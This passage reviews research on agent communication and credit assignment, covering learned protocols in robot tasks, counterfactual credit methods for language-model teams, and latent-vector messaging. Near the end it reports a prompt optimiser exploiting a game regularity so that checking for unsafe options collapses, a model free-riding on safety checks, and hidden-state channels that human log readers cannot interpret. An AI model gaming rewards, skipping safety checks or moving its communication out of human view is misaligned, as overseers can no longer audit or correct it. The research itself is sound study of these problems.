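A learned protocol can also fail because the channel is too narrow. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, rule out this explanation by comparing a learned sender with a hand-designed one that has the same four symbols, or two bits per decision. They say that earlier work did not give the two kinds of sender equal bandwidth. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, for example, the learned sender had one bit per step, while the engineered sender transmitted a vector of real numbers.

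In each of three simulated robot tasks, the sender sees which of four places is the target, but the receiver does not. The designed sender names the place, and the receiver still has to learn what the symbols mean.

- **Vehicle:** an aerial observer directs a ground vehicle. The two never touch.
- **Arms:** two robot arms carry a bar held by friction. The receiver cannot see the bar or the other arm's hand, because otherwise it could follow its partner without a message.
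- **Humanoids:** two humanoid robots carry a box by fixed handles, so each can feel where the other is going.

All agents train with PPO for 15 million steps, with 25 runs per condition. The learned sender uses DIAL with vector quantisation, which sends the index of the nearest vector in a learned set of four. The table gives the average success rate.

| Channel | Vehicle | Arms | Humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|
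| Message without a bit limit | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| Designed, 2 bits | 0.999 | 0.936 | 1.000 |
| Learned, 2 bits | 0.983 | 0.562 | 1.000 |
| None | 0.000 | 0.494 | 0.999 |

The humanoids did not need to communicate. In the vehicle task, the learned channel worked well, but the silent agents learned to stand still, so their results understate how well a vehicle can do without communication. A scripted vehicle that drove to one randomly chosen place succeeded 24.2% of the time.

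In the arms task, the designed sender scored 0.374 higher than the learned one, with a 95% interval of ±0.125. The learned sender scored only 0.068 ± 0.163 higher than silence, so it may have been no better than sending nothing. The runs fell into two groups, one that nearly always succeeded and one that mostly failed, so few runs were near the average of 0.562.

Chauhan and Bera then tried other ways of learning on the arms task, all with two bits.

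| Method | Success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Designed sender | 0.936 ± 0.076 |
| DIAL with vector quantisation, starting from a trained receiver | 0.857 ± 0.096 |
| RIAL | 0.691 ± 0.129 |
| DIAL with vector quantisation | 0.562 ± 0.127 |
| The same, with MAPPO's centralised critic (11 runs) | 0.531 ± 0.191 |
| No messages | 0.494 ± 0.124 |
| ST-DRU | 0.486 ± 0.117 |

RIAL was the only one of these that beat silence when learning from scratch, and it still fell 0.245 short of the designed sender.

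The experiment in the second row is the most revealing. The agents started with the final networks from a run with the designed sender, so the receiver already acted on symbols, but the sender had never learned to produce any and its table of vectors started afresh. Success rose in 16 of the 25 pairs of runs, fell in 2 and stayed the same in 7. Two bits were therefore enough for a learned protocol, and the protocol survived further training. Chauhan and Bera conclude that reinforcement learning fails here because it doesn't find the protocol in the first place.

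The conclusion is plausible and agrees with Eccles and colleagues' account. The size of the improvement is less informative, as Chauhan and Bera acknowledge, because the agents also inherited trained movements and a trained critic, and trained for 15 million steps beyond the original run's 15 million. Training the learned sender from scratch for 30 million steps would show how much the extra practice contributed, but Chauhan and Bera did not test longer training.

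The claim that physical coupling determines the value of a channel has weaker support, because the three tasks differ in much besides coupling and nobody ran the arms task with the bar visible to the receiver. Chauhan and Bera tested Eccles and colleagues' losses only on the vehicle task, where the success rate was 0.931, lower than without the losses. But that task shows no deadlock, and the losses might have helped on the arms task.

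### Pairing agents with strangers

Agents that find a protocol may still be unable to communicate with other agents. Chauhan and Bera paired senders and receivers from different runs of the vehicle task, in all 600 possible combinations. Success fell from 0.980 with the original partner to 0.144 with a partner from another run. This is worse than the 0.242 that the scripted vehicle achieves by guessing without any messages.

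Pairing agents from separately trained teams inevitably causes some loss, because the parity game has two perfect protocols and the teams will choose different ones half the time. A mixed pair wins every game if its teams chose the same protocol and loses every game if they didn't, so the average reward across pairs is 0. Flipping the message bit fixes every losing pair.

No such repair worked for the vehicles. The best single relabelling of the four symbols recovered 17.3% of the loss, and a shuffled relabelling that should have recovered nothing recovered 8.6%. One reason may be that the symbols had no simple meaning, since they carried information about both the target's location and the direction the vehicle should steer.

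Chauhan and Bera prove that, under certain conditions, all optimal protocols are the same apart from relabellings that may vary with the context. But relabelling by context recovered only 14.7%. They attribute this to a lack of data, since two of their four contexts averaged only about nine and two steps.

*Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) found that two agents could earn the maximum reward yet interpret the signals differently about half the time, so that the sender would have acted differently in the receiver's place. Groups that had settled on such mismatched meanings could not adapt to new partners.

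### What becomes of the 2016 ranking

In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, DIAL generally learned faster than RIAL or reached better protocols. Chauhan and Bera found that RIAL did better than DIAL with vector quantisation on both tasks where messages mattered, 0.998 to 0.983 with the vehicle and 0.691 to 0.562 with the arms. The vehicle gap is statistically significant but tiny. The arms gap is larger, but the intervals overlap widely and Chauhan and Bera report no direct test of it.

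The two studies also tested different versions of RIAL. The 2016 version had no baseline, while the newer one uses PPO, whose learned baseline removes some of the noise. The new results therefore do not show that RIAL is generally better, but they undermine the assumption that a gradient through the channel is always the stronger signal.

The parity game suggests why DIAL might fail to find a protocol. Its gradient shrinks as the receiver's response to the message weakens, so it is most useful once the receiver listens. This fits the rise from 0.562 to 0.857 with a trained receiver. In Lo and colleagues' maze, too, DIAL did no better than guessing until the agents had another reason to visit the booth.

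This does not explain why RIAL did better from scratch, since its signal also vanishes when the receiver ignores messages. RIAL may explore more because it samples its messages, while the vector-quantised channel used a single symbol for roughly the first 2 million steps. But ST-DRU also adds noise to its messages, and it did no better than sending no messages. Chauhan and Bera did not report RIAL with a trained receiver, so we don't know which method learns better when the receiver already uses the messages.

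## How do language-model agents learn what to write to each other?

Two language models on a team rarely have to discover a protocol, because both could read and write English before they were trained together. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs in which one model, the Thinker, reasons about a maths problem in writing and another, the Solver, reads that text and answers. Before any joint training, four such pairs solved between 46% and 74% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Training only has to teach each model what writing helps its reader, which is a narrower task than in the parity game.

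### Why text blocks the gradient

A language model writes by drawing one token at a time, and the receiver looks up a vector for each token it reads, so the gradient stops at every draw. A relaxation, which replaces each draw with a blend of words, is awkward because the sender reads its own earlier tokens as it writes and would have to continue from blends it has never seen.

The score route still works, because the log-probability of a whole message is a sum over its tokens:

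$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi(m|o)=\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi(x_t\mid o,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the *t*-th token. The trainer multiplies the whole sum by one number, so if a 300-token plan contains one algebra mistake, all 300 tokens get the same penalty.

COMA and MACC would improve that number by averaging over every message the sender could have sent. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible ten-token messages, so a trainer can only sample a few.

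The simplest choice is to give every agent the team's reward. Many language-model trainers use GRPO, which samples several attempts at the same problem and scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If every attempt succeeds, no agent's policy changes. With a shared reward, the Thinker's score also depends on the Solver's luck, and the Thinker can be rewarded for successes it contributed little to. When Li and colleagues removed the Thinker's text after training, one pair's accuracy fell only from 61.0% to 56.4%, and two other pairs lost less than 2 points. The text therefore probably made no difference on most of the problems these pairs solved.

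### Crediting an agent by leaving it out

Li and colleagues propose counterfactual credit policy optimisation, or CCPO, which compares the team's result with the result when one agent is missing.

1. The Thinker writes four texts for a problem, and the Solver answers once after reading each.
2. The Solver also answers the problem four times with no text from the Thinker.
3. The raw credit for text number *j* is the difference between the two rewards:

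$$\Delta^{(j)}=R_{\text{joint}}^{(j)}-R_{\text{solo}}^{(j)}.$$

4. The trainer rescales the credits, limits their size with a tanh function, and compares each with the others for the same problem.

Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so the Solver's score is instead a mixture of the joint and solo results. The joint result counts for more if the Thinker has been helpful recently. The method generates twelve texts per problem, compared with eight for a shared reward.

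The solo result doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote, so subtracting it as a baseline leaves the average update unchanged. Li and colleagues prove that this reduces the noise if the solo result is closer than zero is to the best possible baseline. But GRPO's baseline is already better than zero, because it compares attempts at the same problem. Within one problem, the four solo results differ only by chance, so subtracting a separate one from each attempt adds noise to the Thinker's credit.

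In the parity game, suppose the receiver follows the rule with probability 0.6 and guesses when there is no message. The average credit for the right bit is then 0.2, as it should be. But each credit is the difference between two rewards of +1 or −1, one from a game with the message and one from a game without it, so its variance is 0.96 + 1 = 1.96, about twice that of the reward alone. Averaging the reward over many games without the message would remove the excess.

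The results fit this analysis fairly well. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after training with GRPO.

| Model used for both agents | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, CCPO | Gaokao 2023, shared reward | Gaokao 2023, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 | 43.9 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 | 38.7 | 39.5 |
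| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 | 57.7 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3 4B (base) | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 57.4 |

CCPO scored higher than the shared reward on MATH500 with all four models, but only by 1 to 2.2 points, and a single score on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 points. The differences on AMC23 are larger, but some favour CCPO and others favour the shared reward. Li and colleagues ran each setting once and advise caution about small differences. With a different optimiser and OLMo 3 7B, the shared reward scored higher on MATH500, at 87.0% to CCPO's 84.4%.

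They also tried having the two models grade themselves and each other, though the checked answer still made up most of the reward. On MATH500, this matched or slightly beat the shared reward in all three pairings they tested.

### Replacing a message and running the rest again

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) covers 84 works up to May 2026 and identifies only one, C3, that explicitly estimated counterfactual credit for single messages. C3 always replaces the sender's message with a different one rather than removing it. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and the condition that makes it exact.

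If everything a later agent reads comes from the team's text transcript, the trainer can cut the transcript at any message, replace that message and let the remaining agents continue from there. COMA needed a critic because StarCraft games could not be rewound in this way.

1. The trainer freezes a copy of the current policies, runs the team and records everything.
2. At each message, it shows the sender the same context again and draws *n* alternative messages.
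3. For each alternative, the later agents run to the final answer *c* times. The average reward is the estimated value Q̂<sub>j</sub>.
4. The credit for each alternative is its value minus the average value of the others:

$$\hat A_j=\hat Q_j-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne j}\hat Q_k.$$

5. PPO updates the policies with these credits.

Suppose a Reasoner writes two plans for a problem, and an Actor attempts the problem four times with each, succeeding three times with the first plan and once with the second. The first plan's credit is 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5, and the second's is −0.5. The one correct solution from the second plan earns +1 when compared with the three wrong ones from the same plan. A shared reward would also have given the second plan positive credit for that correct solution.

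C3 uses COMA's counterfactual advantage, but with real continuations instead of a critic and a few sampled alternatives instead of the full average. It also resembles MACC's sample-mean version, which draws answers from the receiver but has a critic value them. MACC can use the receiver's probability for each of five moves to compute the parity game's 0.2 exactly. A language model has far too many possible replies for that, so C3 has to count wins. In the parity game, with one true and one false message and four answers to each, C3 ranks the true message higher 59% of the time, scores them equally 23% of the time and ranks the false message higher 17% of the time.

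Chen and colleagues prove that the credit is correct on average and that the noise in it has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2n^2}{B(n-1)},$$

where σ² is the variance of the reward after a given message and *B* = *nc* is the number of continuations at that point. The number of agents does not appear in the formula.

Chen and colleagues trained a critic, built on a small pretrained text encoder, on the rollouts C3 had collected. They then used it to rank four alternative plans at points outside its training data. Compared with a reference ranking from 16 fresh continuations per plan, the critic had a rank correlation of 0.29, while C3 reached 0.69 with four continuations per plan. A second set of 16 continuations reached only 0.73, so C3 was close to the ceiling. Giving the critic up to four times as much data did not close the gap. A much larger critic might do better, but the result agrees with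 Moghaddasi's finding that a critic can predict returns well and still estimate the differences between actions poorly.

The researchers trained the Reasoner and Actor, both copies of Qwen3 4B, with three kinds of credit. Two of these are MAPPO, which uses a centralised critic, and MAGRPO, the shared-reward method, which gives every message in a run the same score relative to the average of eight runs. All three methods learned from eight final answers per problem.

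| Benchmark | Token limit per message | MAPPO | MAGRPO | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 512 | 69.3 | 74.5 | 82.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 512 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| CMATH | 512 | 95.3 | 96.1 | 96.3 |
| GSM8K | 512 | 92.9 | 93.4 | 93.4 |
| MATH500 | 2,048 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 89.5 |
| AMC23 | 2,048 | 78.3 | 76.9 | 81.1 |
| Minerva-Math | 2,048 | 59.6 | 60.0 | 59.8 |

At the 512-token limit, the gain of 8.3 points over MAGRPO on MATH500 held across five training runs, with a 95% interval of 7.5 to 9.1, but no other gain over MAGRPO was statistically significant. With the longer limit, the lead on MATH500 shrinks to half a point, and the model scored 88.5% before any of this training. Much of the 8.3-point gain may therefore come from the agents learning to finish within 512 tokens. The results at the longer limit also come from only one trained model per method. The MAGRPO results there come from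 a checkpoint saved before its training collapsed, after which it scored 1.9% on MATH500.

C3 used the fewest training tokens of the three methods in this two-agent team. With C3, the agents write two plans and four solutions to each, or ten messages in all, whereas eight separate runs produce sixteen. At the longer limit, training took 120 million tokens with C3, 192 million with MAPPO and 214 million with MAGRPO.

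The saving disappears if the trainer credits every message in a long chain thoroughly. Suppose a chain has ten messages, and the trainer samples four alternatives to each message and four continuations of each alternative. If it reuses none of these samples between messages, the team writes 760 messages per problem, compared with 80 for eight ordinary runs.

Even thorough sampling does not guarantee a usable signal. Chen and colleagues split each set of continuations in half and checked whether both halves ranked the opening messages alike. The rank correlation was 0.64 in the two-agent chain, 0.16 with three agents and 0.01 with ten. The credit is exact apart from sampling noise, which followed the formula in every case, but the messages' true values lay closer together in the longer chains. The first agent in the ten-agent chain only restates the problem, so there was little to credit.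 Under the paper's model of reliability, the ten-agent chain would need more than 200 continuations per message, instead of four, to match the two-agent correlation.

### What an empty message does to the receiver

Chen and colleagues argue that leaving an agent out, as CCPO does, changes more than the trainer intends. The next agent normally reads a plan and now reads an empty space. Let π(∅) be the probability that the sender would have sent nothing. If the receiver's prompt quotes the message word for word, the distance between the inputs it gets with and without the sender is at least

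$$1-\pi(\varnothing)$$

on a scale from 0 to 1. (The scale is total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two cases give to any event.) A sender that never stays silent puts the distance at 1, so the test shows the receiver only inputs that it never gets in normal operation. More runs do not help, because they measure the same unusual situation more precisely. Lowe and colleagues had the same worry in 2019 when they advised against testing a channel by switching it off.

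The shift harms training less than this suggests, because it adds the same amount to the credit of every alternative message at that point and so does not change their order. It matters when someone compares the credit of different agents, for example to decide which one to drop.

Chen and colleagues compared a three-agent team's average reward with and without the Reasoner's message on 150 problems. They looked closely at 52 problems where the team's answers depended strongly on the message and the alternatives differed in value. The average difference was +0.02 on a reward of 0 or 1, but the average absolute difference was 0.20. Some of that 0.20 is chance, because each estimate rests on few runs. An empty message and a fixed placeholder gave indistinguishable results.

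### When a rerun is faithful

C3 requires the transcript to record everything that affects what happens next, including what each tool returned, what each agent's memory held and who was chosen to speak. Truly random components can instead be resampled, which keeps the credit correct on average but makes it noisier. Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee if something relevant was neither recorded nor resampled, such as a web page that has since changed.

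The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a log cannot show which of two messages is better. A model always writes the message that matches a hidden fact, and it always succeeds. In one possible world, message 1 always works and message 0 works only when it matches the hidden fact. In another, the roles are reversed. The log is identical in both worlds, but message 1 is better by half a point in the first and worse by half a point in the second.

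Zhang also separates three operations that people call replay: feeding the old text back into the model, resuming the model from its saved internal state, and restoring the external environment from a checkpoint. Feeding the text back can produce slightly different probabilities from resuming, so Zhang recommends repeating runs that should be identical to see how much they vary.

### Sharing luck between the two runs

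When a trainer compares a real run with an alternative run, random differences after the two diverge add noise to the comparison. Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, remove much of this noise by giving both runs the same random numbers. They call the alternative run a twin world and the method TWICE.

TWICE samples each token using Gumbel random numbers, as the Gumbel-softmax trick does but without the smoothing, and labels the numbers by turn, line and position. It draws fresh numbers for the alternative decision and reuses the original ones in every later turn. The credit is the difference between the two outcomes, D = U − U′.

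In the parity game with *s*<sub>1</sub> = 1, a receiver that follows the rule with probability 0.6 wins 60% of the time when it receives the right bit and 40% when it receives the wrong one.

| Outcome of one pair of runs | Separate luck | Shared luck |
|---|---|---|
| Right bit wins, wrong bit loses | 36% | 20% |
| Same result for both | 48% | 80% |
| Wrong bit wins, right bit loses | 16% | 0% |

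The average difference is 0.4 in both columns. The average takes 48 pairs to reach two standard errors from zero with separate luck, and 16 with shared luck. Whenever the two outcomes in a shared-luck pair differ, the better one comes from the right bit.

In general, shared randomness multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes. Zhang's survey also notes that shared randomness changes the variance of the estimate but not the quantity being estimated, provided each run on its own still follows the policy.

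Surio and colleagues tested TWICE on single agents that answer questions by searching a fixed set of documents, so the model that receives a decision is the one that made it, at a later turn. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 3B. To check the credit TWICE assigns, they estimated the true value of 1,036 decisions from 128 runs each. CRR also reruns the episode with another decision, but with independent randomness. VinePPO estimates the value of each turn from fresh continuations.

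| Method | Average exact-match score on seven benchmarks | Tokens generated, relative to GRPO | Credit with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4% | 1.00 | 31.8% |
| VinePPO | 40.8% | 3.20 | 18.6% |
| CRR | 40.3% | 1.70 | 21.7% |
| TWICE | 42.7% | 1.70 | 6.9% |

CRR and TWICE had the same token budget, so comparing them is a good test of shared randomness. How the random numbers are labelled also matters. With one random seed per episode, changing the length of one turn misaligns the random numbers for every later token, and ρ fell from 0.57 to 0.29.

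The same method should work for a team, where the receiver could reuse its random numbers after each alternative message, but Surio and colleagues did not try it. A teammate's whole plan may change the receiver's reply so much that reusing the numbers helps little. In the study's data, ρ was 0.72 for decisions that hardly mattered and 0.21 for those that mattered most. The method also depends on tools that return the same answer when called again. When the researchers made retrieval unreliable, ρ fell to 0.36, though TWICE still beat CRR by 1.7 points.

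### Credit for finding something out

An agent may have to give something up to learn a fact before it can pass it on. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studies this with a two-agent text game. Each agent must choose from its own list of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, by paying 0.10 and giving up the chance to earn a safe reward from a small job of its own. The agent that finds out can then post a warning.

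Malenfant varied the share of the team's reward that went to the agent that bore the burden of checking. GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when its share was just below the level at which checking became worthwhile for the agent itself, and always checked when its share was just above that level, although checking helped the team in both cases. This is free-riding in the economic sense.

Malenfant fine-tuned open models on this game, but also tried rewriting only the prompts, which works on commercial models too. The prompt-rewriting tool, GEPA, has a language model read scored transcripts and propose better instructions. Guided only by the game's score, GEPA raised Muse Spark 1.1's team success from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate of checking fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new prompts relied on a regularity in the game, that the most attractive option was always the unsafe one. Malenfant designed the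 CREDIT method to prevent this.

1. It builds four versions of each game that look identical to the agents and differ only in which options are unsafe.
2. For each agent and version, it plays the game once with the agent checking, and once for each alternative in which it does its own job instead.
3. The net value of checking in version *h* is

$$\mathrm{VOI}(h)=R(\text{check},h)-\max_a R(a,h),$$

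where *R* is the game's score, costs included, and *a* runs over the alternatives.

4. The agent earns credit only if it checks in all four versions and the value is positive in each. The credit is the smallest of the four values.
5. GEPA proposes new prompts from these replays, and CREDIT keeps the ones that score best.

A check has a net value of 0.35 if it turns a team failure into a success, and −0.225 if the partner would have chosen safely anyway. Each game needs at least sixteen replays, some of them partial.

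The table shows the team success of Muse Spark 1.1 when Malenfant changed which option was unsafe after fixing the prompts.

| Prompts | Most attractive option unsafe | No pattern | Least attractive option unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.2% | 89.1% | 100% |
| GEPA | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |
| CREDIT | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Smaller models gained less. In the first setting, OLMo 7B reached 42.2% with CREDIT and 2.9% with GEPA. Both the training games and the credit rule differ in this comparison, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

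CREDIT's prompts also made Muse check every time, even when this was wasteful. In the first setting, 40.9% of checks beat the best alternative, compared with 7.3% in the last, where the model would have chosen safely without help. GEPA's shortcut could earn up to 1.00 per game in the first setting, while checking could earn 0.55. CREDIT's team earned less reward in the training conditions but still worked when the pattern changed.

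### Passing activations instead of words

If the trainer has both models' weights, the sender can transmit some of its activations instead of sampling tokens. The trainer can then differentiate the receiver's error with respect to every number in the message, as in DIAL, and find out how the message should change without reruns.

In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), the sender transmits its last layer's hidden states, one vector for each position in its message. A small trainable adapter rescales and transforms these vectors, and the receiver then reads them between two marker tokens, in place of the usual word vectors. *Thought Blocks* (2026) freezes the language model and trains only a separate writer, which directly builds the message in the format of the model's own working memory. In earlier systems of this kind, the sender had to run through a sequence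 of hidden reasoning steps to produce such a memory.

The messages can be large. The agents in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) fill in a masked text gradually instead of writing from left to right, and at set points they exchange four vectors of 128 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, each exchange can carry 8,192 bits, about as much as 480 tokens from a vocabulary of 130,000. The sender in *J-Comm* (2026) passes on a fixed number of its reasoning steps, so it can reason for longer without sending more.

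These channels lose the advantage of a language the agents already share. A receiver that understands English has never learned to read another model's hidden states, so the agents again need a protocol, which the adapters have to supply. Each system keeps its messages close to what the receiver has already learned. *Hidden Messages* scales its vectors to the typical size of the model's word vectors. *J-Comm* first links two models with the same vocabulary, using their shared tokens as matching points between their internal representations, and then extends the link to models with different vocabularies.

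A closed commercial model cannot send or receive vector messages through an ordinary text interface, and a person reading the log sees only numbers. Replay also gets harder because a transcript of the words no longer captures the team's whole state. Anyone who wanted to use C3 on these agents would have to store every vector they exchanged.
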